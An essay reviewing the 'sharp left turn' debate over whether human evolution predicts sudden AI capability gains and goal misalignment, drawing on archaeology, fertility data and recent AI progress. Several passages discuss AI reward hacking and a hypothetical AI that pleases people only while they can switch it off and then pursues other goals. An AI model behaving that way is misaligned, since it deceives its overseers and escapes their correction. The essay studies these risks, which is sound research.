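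This hypothesis matters for Pope's argument that no individual brain had to become much better at anything. If Morgan is right, a change in how individuals think removed the limit, and passing on more learning would not have been enough. That would make Soares's idea that humans acquired a general way of thinking more plausible as part of the explanation.

In a reply to Kulveit's post, Jacob Cannell argues that language made the difference. He says civilization needs each generation to pass on enough new knowledge to make up for the knowledge lost when people die. Without symbolic language, he argues, none of Kulveit's channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. A young orangutan can learn from its mother that a fruit is good to eat, but she can't tell it what her own mother did in a drought before either of them was born.

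Cannell's reply is a good defense of Pope because it explains how animals could learn from one another for millions of years without taking off. Kulveit doubts that the explanation is literally true but says it would support his own position if it were. He compares language to plugging a modem into each end of an old telephone line, which suddenly lets the same wire carry much more. Like the 128-bit string, language would be a discovery that made existing channels more useful, and the change could be abrupt.

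The likely dates suggest a slower change. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) assessed how people would have had to pass on each of 103 practices for it to survive. The practices all appeared in the Paleolithic, the long period before farming. They think people could explain things openly to one another by at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps by combining gestures with speech. They put the crucial period for modern language much later, between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Since early speech left no direct trace, these dates depend on archaeologists' judgments about how hard ancient skills were to learn.

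Cultural evolution may also be difficult to start. A commenter on Kulveit's post called it a catch-22, because culture has to build up for generations before it gives much advantage, but there is little selection for it until then. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* provides some support for this from a tournament between learning strategies, in which those that refined existing behavior generally did poorly where others had not already done some refining. This may be the best answer to Kulveit's suspicion about an untouched gain, since natural selection could have left it alone because the first steps toward it didn't improve fitness.

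Even a species that has started accumulating culture can spend a long time passing on things that don't work. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants worked on a problem and then left instructions for the next group. Wasteful methods that had no effect could develop and survive because people found them appealing, much as bloodletting did in medicine. Pope's estimate that culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes treats everything people retain as progress, which is another reason it is probably too high.

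### Three million years of stone tools

Chipped stone is the only technology with a record that covers the whole of human evolution. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) used this record to look for the point at which toolmaking became too complex to manage without cumulative culture. They measured complexity by counting the *procedural units*, or distinct techniques, used to make a tool, such as switching to a soft hammer or preparing the surface that the hammer will strike.

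They needed to know how complex tools could get without cumulative culture. For this they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, tools that inexperienced people made in experiments, and the results of striking flakes at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

- From 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, toolmaking took 1 to 6 procedural units, no more than in these comparison cases.
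- From 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago, it took 4 to 7, which is slightly more.
- After about 600,000 years ago, it took 5 to 18.

The last increase came before our species existed. Archaeologists also find regular hearths and stone blades fixed to handles from around this time. So culture was probably accumulating well before *Homo sapiens*, and perhaps before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

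The date is less certain than it looks. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) describes 145 archaeological entries from 100 sites, none of them in Asia, South America or West Africa. Most entries come from the last few thousand years. Sites with many tools are also more likely to show rare techniques, but the dataset doesn't record how many tools each site had.

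An earlier analysis of 1,197 groups of tools, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022), found that by about 1.8 million years ago some were probably too complex to have been made by random flaking. The best-supported dates for any shift to faster accumulation were within the last million years. But after Paige allowed for the loss of older sites, the 90% probability range covered the entire record, from the present to 3.39 million years ago. Paige concluded that cumulative culture evolved gradually.

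Stone tools also show only part of what people could make. The oldest known wooden spears are about 500,000 years old and survived in waterlogged ground in northern Europe. People in Africa may have made similar spears much earlier, but the wood would have rotted.

The earliest stone tools are also hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether their makers learned from one another. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost their knowledge. If they taught or copied one another throughout, they did so for more than a million years before complexity rose quickly, which would count against the idea that transmission alone causes a jump. But *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) showed that capuchin monkeys in Brazil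 make sharp flakes by accident when they crack nuts, so a simple flake is weak evidence that its maker learned toolmaking from others.

### Where the jump lies

The table lists the main developments in order. The last column assumes 20 years per generation, as Pope does. Several dates are rough, and archaeologists dispute some of them.

| Years ago | Development | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | First known stone tools | 165,000 |
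| 1.5 million | First signs of the use of fire | 75,000 |
| 600,000 | Rapid rise in the complexity of stone tools | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* | 15,000 |
| 55,000 | Main spread of *Homo sapiens* out of Africa | 2,750 |
| 12,000 | Farming | 600 |
| 5,000 to 6,000 | Writing | 250 to 300 |
| 250 | Industry | About 12 |

The date of the jump depends on the measure. It is about 600,000 years ago if measured by stone tools, about 55,000 years ago by the spread of our species, and as late as farming and industry by population. Symbolic objects, such as ornaments, become much more common after about 45,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico cite work concluding that this rise is real, not just a result of better preservation. They also cite a study of present-day African foragers, who leave behind few lasting symbolic objects. A lack of such objects therefore doesn't show that earlier people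 thought differently.

These dates fit poorly with a single switch from slow genes to fast culture. If culture had advanced 100,000 times faster than genes starting 600,000 years ago, one human generation would have brought as much progress as two million years of genetic evolution. Yet over the next 30,000 generations, the most complex stone toolmaking went from 7 procedural units to 18. Procedural units are a crude measure of knowledge, but people probably added very little to their culture in most generations. The rate must have risen a great deal later.

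One commenter on Kulveit's post argued that the change came with our species, because Neanderthal stone tools supposedly stayed the same for half a million years. Paige found no qualitative difference between Neanderthals and early modern humans in how complex or varied their tools were. This makes a sudden advantage at the start of *Homo sapiens* less likely, but it doesn't fully answer the commenter, because Paige compared levels of complexity and not rates of change.

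Another commenter thought farming was the best candidate for a sharp left turn. Early *Homo sapiens* were hunter-gatherers with tools and populations like those of their neighbors, and were only moderately better at competing with them. People then took up farming independently in six places, and something fundamentally different began. If the commenter is right, this strengthens the earlier objection about farming, because people had by then been passing on knowledge for hundreds of thousands of years.

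A later jump doesn't necessarily need a new cause, because cultural growth can feed on itself. More people have more ideas, and the better technology that results can feed more people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population first doubles in 100,000 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first ten doublings take almost 200,000 years in total, but the tenth takes only about 195 years. Even though growth followed the same rule throughout, someone looking back would see a long flat stretch and then a sudden jump.

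This is a reasonable reply on Pope's behalf, but it doesn't explain why separate populations started farming within several thousand years of one another. The commenter suspects that the human brain stayed the same size after 300,000 years ago but became better organized. Such a change would be nearly invisible in fossils. To show that small genetic changes can matter, the commenter cites a gene that affects connections between brain cells and made mice better at solving puzzles. But that gene helps distinguish humans from other apes, so it doesn't show that anything important changed in the last 300,000 years.

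Climate is a simpler explanation. The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and farming is much easier in warm and stable conditions. People may already have known enough about plants and animals to farm but been held back by the climate. This would be an overhang like the one Pope describes, but with a different obstacle. Farming was also invented repeatedly, which suggests that it wasn't a rare accident like finding Kulveit's 128-bit string, though this isn't evidence about how culture began.

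### How much of Pope's premise survives

Pope's claim that animals lose everything they learn is false as stated. There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that no other animal has a body of knowledge that keeps growing as ours does. In other species, learned knowledge either stays about the same or improves within narrow limits.

Humans also very likely could not have jumped ahead without cumulative culture, since nobody could get from stone tools to a spacecraft in one lifetime. The commenter who described the catch-22 took this as a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's use of the Moon landing, which resembles Soares's. The astronauts and engineers had trained exhaustively in skills that others had built up over centuries, so the landing was less of a leap beyond their training than it seems. On this view, cultural evolution was a one-time gain, and an AI could not separate itself from humans the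 way humans separated themselves from apes.

The evidence doesn't show that culture alone was enough, or that the ability to pass on more learning started the change. Archaeologists can estimate when tools became more complex, and experiments can show that one animal learned from another. Neither can isolate a single cause, because human evolution happened only once and many things changed together. Between the first stone tools and the first modern humans, brain size roughly tripled, from about 450 to 1,400 cubic centimeters. Childhood also became longer, and people began to use fire and language. Each of these changes could have made culture more useful, and culture could also have favored each of them.

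Pope could reply that progress is sudden whenever a species gains access to any large unused resource. Kulveit accepts that this broader claim is more likely to be true, but points out that it implies much less about AI. Lost learning is a specific resource, and Pope can argue that AI developers don't waste learning on a similar scale. If the resource could be anything from the energy in firewood to a better way of communicating, Pope would need to show that AI development has no large unused resource of any kind.

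Pope's rule for setting human evolution aside applies only if we understand what caused the human jump. We know one necessary factor and have several plausible candidates for the rest. That makes it hard to justify 90% confidence that culture was sufficient, so the human jump is still some evidence about search processes in general.

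## Evidence from human behavior: whether people abandoned genetic fitness

The alignment-failure claim depends on people having learned what genetic fitness is and still pursued other things, regardless of what made human abilities jump. Some critics reply that humans have done extremely well by the measure of genetic fitness. Others agree that people neglect it but see no lesson for AI in that.

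### Offers a fitness maximizer would accept

Soares defended his view of human behavior in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (October 2022). He thinks people conflate two claims. The first is that humans do not literally optimize for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly give up some of it for other things. The second, which he admits is more controversial, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness.

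He tests the first claim with imaginary offers:

- Someone will remove your enjoyment of scenery and art and install a module that does the same job, such as getting you to settle where food is plentiful, by calculating further ahead than instinct can. You will stay just as attractive to mates.
- Your children can move from biological bodies to silicon, leaving their genomes behind.
- You will die now, and something built from your atoms will spread your genes as effectively as those atoms can.

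A fitness maximizer would gladly accept the first and third offers, but would see the second as losing nearly everything that matters about having children. Soares expects most people to react very differently.

A commenter objected that people's refusal to have their love of art removed proves little, because agreeing would probably harm their standing with others, so a fitness maximizer would also refuse. Actual behavior is better evidence. Byrnes points out that if people explicitly wanted fitness, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. A few men do go to extraordinary lengths to father children this way, including doctors who broke the law, but they are rare, which supports Soares's point.

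Perhaps our ancestors lacked the concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made it their goal. But they could count grandchildren, and having as many as possible would have been a good substitute. That did not become people's overriding goal either.

Soares's first claim is also standard in evolutionary psychology. According to a researcher's comment on his post, the field stopped seeing humans as fitness maximizers in the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that people have many specialized adaptations, such as those for finding food or choosing mates. These adaptations track things that used to correlate with fitness.

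The second claim needs more support than this. Soares argues that two goals that agree in ordinary conditions tend to diverge when a capable system pursues one of them to an extreme. Loving your children and spreading your genes went together throughout the human past, but parents would probably still love children who gave up their genomes. The argument is plausible, but nobody has observed people in such an extreme situation.

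### What birth rates show

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.25 live births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The rate was about 5 in the 1960s, according to Università Cattolica's (2025) summary of a later UN report. A population needs roughly 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, and 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68% of the world's people, are below that level, according to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*.

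The world as a whole may be below replacement too. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who conclude that humanity probably fell below replacement by 2026. They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.20 children per woman, because more children die young in poor countries, as bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* explains. In the UN's central projection, global fertility doesn't fall below replacement for about two more decades.

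These figures are weaker evidence that people have abandoned fitness than they seem, because they count births rather than surviving children. The human population grew very slowly for most of its history, so the average woman must have left only slightly more than two children who lived to have children of their own. For example, she might have had six and lost four. A woman today who has two children and raises both does about as well.

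Fitness is relative, so if everyone had half as many children, nobody's relative fitness would change. The better evidence for Soares's argument is that people have fewer children than they could. Many couples in rich countries could feed and raise eight children, but very few try.

People may have fewer children than they want, so we can't infer their motives from birth rates alone. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* reports a United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries. Most wanted two or three children, and nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they wanted. Obstacles therefore explain part of why people have so few children, but even two or three is far fewer than a fitness maximizer would choose.

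Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that births have recently fallen most outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. This doesn't suggest that people stop having children because they understand evolution. The two economists conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none. If so, people with the same desires as their grandparents are making different choices because the costs have changed, which fits Soares's view that old drives now have new consequences.

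Natural selection could eventually reverse the fall. If 1% of people had twice as many surviving children as everyone else, and every child inherited the tendency, their descendants would be a majority in seven generations. But that would take well over a century, and technology can change people's choices much faster.

### The case that humans are a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell instead measures evolution's success by a total, something like the number of copies of a species' genes. There are about 8 billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and Cannell puts the human score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He accuses Soares of criticizing one detail of a design while ignoring how well it performed.

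Cannell says a real alignment failure would have been extinction, caused by humans becoming so intelligent that they no longer bothered to reproduce. If this were common, he argues, archaeologists should have found ruins left by other species that became intelligent, such as dinosaurs or elephants. But only one species is known to have built a civilization, so the lack of ruins may just mean that high intelligence is rare. Cannell also acknowledges that if humans had failed in this way, nobody would be here to discuss it.

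The forum user TekhneMakre objected that natural selection doesn't favor a large total population. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but every copy slightly reduces everyone's reproduction. The gene will still spread through the whole species, even if the species then dies out. Cannell replied that selection between groups works against such genes, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre has the better argument about the biology, because selection between whole species is usually much weaker than selection within them.

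The two continued their discussion in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where Cannell gave a more formal version of his argument. Let E be the world's score by evolution's measure, and B its score by the measure that human brains pursue. Cannell argues that for about 10,000 years people have mostly pushed the world toward higher B, and E has risen enormously, so any mismatch between B and E must have had little effect.

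TekhneMakre argued that people developed technology for their own reasons, and that their numbers grew because technology is useful for almost anything. An AI with the wrong goal might similarly do a great deal of good as long as its goal and its developers' goal required the same things. TekhneMakre also hopes that the copying of DNA will end, and took such hopes as evidence about where human goals lead. Cannell thought it circular to count a failure that has only been predicted as evidence, but he too hoped that people would eventually pursue something besides multiplying.

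Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AIs. A large population can serve an objective well even if most of its members don't, because their differences average out. He compares a single AI that suddenly took over to one medieval person conquering the world by magic, and gives only a 50% to 90% chance that the world would then still score reasonably well on fitness. His reassurance therefore doesn't cover the case that most worries Soares, an AI that can threaten the world more or less by itself.

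Katja Grace uses an even broader measure of success in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She takes natural selection in the widest sense to favor whatever tends to exist, whether a gene, an idea or a rock at the bottom of a mountain. Humans might spread to other galaxies and last a very long time, which Grace finds surprisingly good for a species driven by urges suited to life 200,000 years ago. She also sees a large chance that people will ruin that prospect.

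One reply was that Grace had replaced selection among individuals with the survival of the group. A more important reply was that surviving and spreading help with almost any goal, so it isn't surprising that humans pursue them. If AI follows the same pattern, it will be very good at surviving, but it won't necessarily do what its developers want.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, whose 2023 argument Byrnes also discusses, denies that natural selection was optimizing humans for fitness. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait. Someone who breeds moths to be pale is selecting for paleness, and the genes for paleness have high fitness only because the breeder keeps choosing them. When the selection comes from birds instead, the favored color can change from pale to dark and back, so there is no fixed target.

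Sotala thinks natural selection gave people desires for sex, children and many unrelated things, and that people still have these desires. Parents weighed children against other needs long before modern contraception. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Another reader suspected this was an extreme case. Sotala concludes that human aims have carried over rather well, and that an AI trained consistently for one thing might do even better.

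The most detailed reply came from a commenter who accepted most of Sotala's biology. The commenter argued that moth colors change according to what helps moths survive and reproduce, so it is reasonable to describe survival and reproduction as the objective. AI training can have shifting targets too. For example, a Go program that practices against copies of itself may win with a simple trick until the copies learn to defend against it.

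The commenter mainly argued that Soares's argument doesn't require new drives. An AI might make people happy only because they can switch it off, while wanting something else all along. Once they can't switch it off, the same desire leads to different behavior. Abstract drives are especially prone to such changes in behavior because they don't specify a particular action. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, but people didn't eradicate a disease until the 20th century.

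Sotala answered that he accepts the weak claim that a drive may stop having its intended effects when circumstances change. But he thinks human history counts against the strong claim that behavior will then become almost unrecognizable, since an ancient warrior would understand why people wanted to get rid of smallpox. The commenter replied that the weak claim is enough to support the argument.

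The warrior's approval is reassuring only because he shares our drives. In the comparison with AI, he corresponds to an earlier version of the model, not to its developers. If a model has learned the wrong goal, its developers cannot take comfort in the earlier version's approval of its current behavior. Sotala's optimism is therefore reasonable if training produces the desires that developers want, but not if it produces desires that merely led to the right behavior in training.

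### Separate training runs

Pope, unlike Cannell, accepts that human values are almost completely misaligned with genetic fitness. He thinks this was easy to predict from how evolution works. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he rejects the usual account, in which natural selection trained humans in the ancestral environment and humans now live in an unfamiliar one.

Nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. Each brain learns from its own rewards and prediction errors, starting at birth. A person who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating ice cream. Pope therefore compares ancestral and modern people to two copies of a system trained separately on different data. Differences in their behavior would be unsurprising, and wouldn't show that a single trained model changes its behavior when given new inputs.

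This is a strong objection to the common version of the analogy, and it fits the fact that people learn most of their specific tastes during life. But some changes have happened within one lifetime. Many women who grew up without the contraceptive pill began taking it as adults in the 1960s. They were responding to a new option with desires they already had, which is much closer to how a trained model acts in a new situation. Pope could reply that adults keep learning, so they are never simply like a model whose training has ended.

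Separate training runs can also go wrong. The innate rewards for sweetness and sex have changed little, but people now learn in a different environment, so these rewards produce behavior that serves genetic fitness less well. A developer who used an old reward function to train a new model in a new environment could have the same problem.

### Ev's surprise

Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with one centered on this problem. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns during life and innate drives to guide it. For example, pain discourages injury, and a sweet taste rewards eating sugary food. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it until people behave as she hoped, then leaves and comes back in 2025.

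People still avoid pain and like sweet things, but much of what they do with these drives would surprise her:

- Some care intensely about things she could never have predicted in detail, such as the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo.
- Some dislike parts of her design and change them, using Ozempic to reduce hunger or hormonal birth control to prevent pregnancy.
- They have invented things that satisfy the drives more directly than anything in her test environment did, such as ice cream, video games and fentanyl.

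Byrnes describes the third pattern as a drift toward *reward hacking*, which means getting the reward without doing what the designer meant it to encourage. Cultures seem to move in that direction over long periods and with better technology. He doesn't think everyone wants reward hacking, since someone can know that cocaine would feel good and still not want any.

Byrnes also imagines that Ev has designed many other species and always checks on them after 5,000 generations. When an animal's behavior surprises her, it is usually because of an outside change, such as a colder climate. Humans changed their own surroundings faster and more drastically than any other species.

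The story keeps the central part of Soares's argument. In Ev's tests, people behaved in ways that served fitness, but she hadn't made fitness anyone's explicit goal, and its absence mattered more as people gained power over their environment. The story also includes much of Pope's view, since Ev writes the learning algorithm and the rewards herself, as engineers would, and each human life is a training run.

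The comparison is still loose in one respect, because Ev's surprise built up over about 5,000 generations, each of which learned from the one before. A single AI that kept learning might preserve its values better than a long chain of descendants would. A series of AIs that trained one another would be closer to the story.

One objection is that Ev was careless. She could have predicted that people who like sugar would invent sweeter food, and AI developers can try to do better. Byrnes hopes they will, but points out that such surprises look obvious only afterwards, and that an AI able to invent new technology will have options nobody has thought of.

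Developers can also supervise their systems, while Ev was away for the whole 100,000 years. Byrnes accepts that this difference is important. He doesn't expect testing before release to give much confidence, because he has observed a huge amount of human behavior and still has little idea what humanity will be like in the far future. Supervision during use could help more, since people can correct a system when it first surprises them. But Byrnes expects developers to build AIs that learn and work without a person approving each step, which would make the AIs' situation more like that of Ev's humans.

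A commenter added that developers give their models far more information about what they want than Ev gave her humans. Language models train on court judgments, moral philosophy and many accounts of how people felt, and some also train on written rules of conduct. Ev could give humans only crude drives for things like food and comfort. Byrnes replied that he was asking whether good motives would last once an AI kept changing its own ideas and options. The commenter's point is a good reason to expect models to understand what people want, but it doesn't show whether they will still act on it after such changes.

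### Facts and definitions

The people in this debate agree about most of the facts. They disagree mainly about which result to count as evolution's objective.

| Possible objective | How humans have done |
|---|---|
| Each person consciously aims at fitness | Almost nobody does |
| Each person leaves as many copies of their genes as they can | Most fall far short |
| Many copies of human genes exist | Extremely well so far |
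| Humanity or its creations last a very long time | Too early to tell |
| People keep the drives that selection favored | Mostly yes |

No discovery about human behavior could show which row is right, because evolution has no intentions. Soares accepts this but isn't reassured. He imagines an AI deciding that human wishes are too incoherent to count as clear goals, and not caring about them anyway. The parallel is imperfect because people, unlike evolution, can say what they want and retrain a system that gets it wrong.

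After debating Cannell, TekhneMakre stopped saying that humans were misaligned with evolution and called them "selection-misaligned" instead, meaning that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced agents that pursue another. The new term doesn't imply that evolution wants anything. Humans fit that definition, which shows that strong selection for a result doesn't guarantee an agent that aims at it.

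The choice between the rows is less arbitrary for AI, because developers have intentions. They wouldn't consider an AI aligned just because it survived or made many copies of itself, so the third and fourth rows, which Cannell and Grace rely on, are poor guides. Sotala's row, the last one, is a good guide if developers reward exactly what they want. If they reward a stand-in, such as people's approval, the first two rows fit better, because a model could keep the drive it learned and still fail to do what developers intended. Researchers have to study trained models to find out which of these describes AI training.

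## Evidence from AI progress: autonomous learning and sudden gains

In his reply to Soares, Pope assumes that AI training already lets knowledge outlast the learner, as culture does for humans. Byrnes doesn't dispute that language models absorb a huge amount of human knowledge. But he thinks human progress needs two things besides passing on ideas, and that AI may change a great deal when it gets them. We can test parts of this against the record of AI progress.

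### Three ingredients of human progress

Byrnes lists the ingredients in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*:

1. **Generation.** People come up with ideas and pass them on.
2. **Selection.** They keep the ideas that are true or useful and drop the rest.
3. **Open-ended accumulation.** They build new ideas on the ones they kept, with no obvious limit.

If you lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. This is *autonomous learning*, open-ended improvement by a system that makes, judges and accumulates its own ideas. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, could do it too, because the rules of chess determine the result of every game. A proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, can play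 the same role in mathematics.

Most subjects have no such checker. In law, business or military strategy, people rely partly on experience and partly on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent. Mathematicians built nearly all of modern mathematics this way, without proof assistants.

In January 2025, Byrnes thought public AI models had the first ingredient but lacked selection that accumulates. A chatbot might notice a mistake halfway through a problem, but the correction lasted only while it stayed in the context window, the text a model can work with at one time. A scientist who notices a mistake, by contrast, can drop the belief for good, and the next textbook will leave it out. Byrnes expects an AI with all three ingredients to go as far beyond present knowledge as we have gone beyond the knowledge of ancient Egypt.

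### The exchange with Pope

Byrnes had raised this in a 2023 comment on Pope's essay. He proposed that a fast takeoff could also happen if somebody got autonomous learning to work stably in language models. AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its type to work at all, and it became superhuman within days. A version for language models would presumably not be limited to one subject.

Pope answered that autonomous learning requires only that a system be better at judging outputs than at producing them. Such a system can then make many attempts, score them and train on the best. On this view, models can already learn autonomously in some subjects, up to the limit of their judgment.

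Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 10% of problems right, and that it accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it will accept 90 right ones and 90 wrong ones, so half of its new training data will be correct. If training on this data raises its success rate to 50%, the same acceptance rates will make its next batch of data 90% correct. Progress stops when the remaining errors are ones that the model reliably mistakes for right answers. This can't happen with a perfect checker such as Lean, which accepts no wrong answers.

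In 2025 Byrnes called Pope's answer incomplete. He added that discernment can improve without an outside source of right answers, as it does in people who spend years thinking about mathematics. Pope had already allowed that a model's judgment might improve along with its outputs, so their views were closer than they may seem. Neither could show how far such improvement goes before it levels off.

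Another participant in the 2023 discussion asked why autonomous learning should produce a jump when other advances had not. Byrnes compared two ways to spend a week looking for a good AI experiment. You can read randomly chosen papers at exactly one second per word, or follow whatever seems promising and stop to think. The second is obviously better for a person. The participant agreed, but pointed out that predicting text was still the more efficient way to train the AI systems of the time. They argued that autonomous learning would cause a fast takeoff only if it suddenly became far more efficient, and that a sudden improvement in any other method would do the same.

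By 2025 Byrnes himself expected the change to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

### What AI has proved since January 2025

Byrnes remarked in January 2025 that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture, and joked that he hadn't checked the news for several hours. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes what happened in six months of 2026:

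- In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.
- In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.
- In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.
- On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

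The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with a simpler version of the mathematics and then led the search toward a setting where he thought two ideas might combine. He says Claude made an important suggestion near the end. So the most famous of these results came from a person and an AI working together, and the person did some of the selection. The unit distance result is closer to what Byrnes said was missing.

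These results make Byrnes's remark outdated, but not his main argument. He had already accepted that proof assistants would let AI keep improving at mathematics, and his doubts were about subjects without a checker. Still, Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not which of countless valid steps leads toward a proof, so Claude's suggestion is some evidence of discernment.

The form of the proof supports the opposite conclusion. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had meanwhile drafted a rival 900-page proof without AI. Others are still checking it, but if it is correct, the human proof is far shorter. A checker rewards correct proofs, while mathematicians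 also look for ideas they can understand and reuse.

Williams also says that this kind of intelligence might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields but struggle to plan a wedding. The jump claim requires ability across a broad range of tasks, so even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only weak support for it.

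### Memory and continual learning

The library of Lean code outlasted the project, and other people and models can build on it, much as people build on written culture. But solving one problem doesn't by itself make a model with frozen parameters better at the next, whereas a mathematician who spends months on a proof learns from the work.

*Continual learning*, in which a model's parameters keep changing as it works, would remove this difference. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still treated it as something to come. In *Dylan Patel*, his introduction to an interview about the AI industry, he says continual learning will "eventually" be one of the forces that favor the largest companies (Patel, 2026).

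Developers have two substitutes. One is to have the model keep notes and read them later, as the DeepMind researchers suggested in 2022. Byrnes doubts this is enough, because he thinks changing a model's parameters can do things that having it read more text can't. In the 2023 discussion he said that nothing you could show a person in ten minutes would give them a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch, and that having many copies of the person work together wouldn't help.

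The other substitute is to train the next model on what the last one worked out. A participant in the same discussion thought this was usually fairly straightforward. Such training has become a large part of AI development. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data Anthropic released in December 2026, mentions that the company uses a lot of computing power for synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and has thousands of internal reinforcement-learning environments.

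So AI systems accumulate what they discover, but mostly from one training run to the next. Developers decide what goes into each run and can test the resulting model. In the scenario that worries Soares, an AI gains abilities without any update that could also correct its goals. Retraining is safer in this respect because every run can include alignment training. Continual learning would bring AI closer to Soares's scenario, especially if a model learned for weeks without anyone testing it again.

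### Smooth curves and sudden gains

Researchers argued about sudden gains long before these results. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones abruptly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method often created the jump. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will score about 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95%, 77%. The score rises much more sharply than the model's skill, though the score is still what matters to someone who needs the correct answer.

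The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it less sensitive to the scoring of any single test. Its best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The *Epoch Brief* of November 11 described this as ahead of the trend. Five points is a little over four months of growth at the earlier rate, so the jump was noticeable but small. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

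The same step looks much bigger on some individual tests. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 reports about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and for its own Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. In percentage points, progress was about six times as fast in the last two months as in the eleven before. But the odds of success rose about tenfold in the first period and 2.6-fold in the second, so their monthly growth rate only a little more than doubled.

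AI progress accelerated earlier, in 2024, around the arrival of *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Epoch AI found this acceleration on three of four measures. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task. If so, the gains were less general than they appear from the other measures.

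METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a human, before models usually fail at it. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months and has more recently doubled about every three and a half, which raises yearly growth from a factor of 3.3 to about 10.

Companies also track *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much. The table, with figures from 机器之心, shows how loosely pretraining loss and the index can be related. AECI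 is Anthropic's version of the index. The two companies measure loss on different text, so the middle column is only comparable between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
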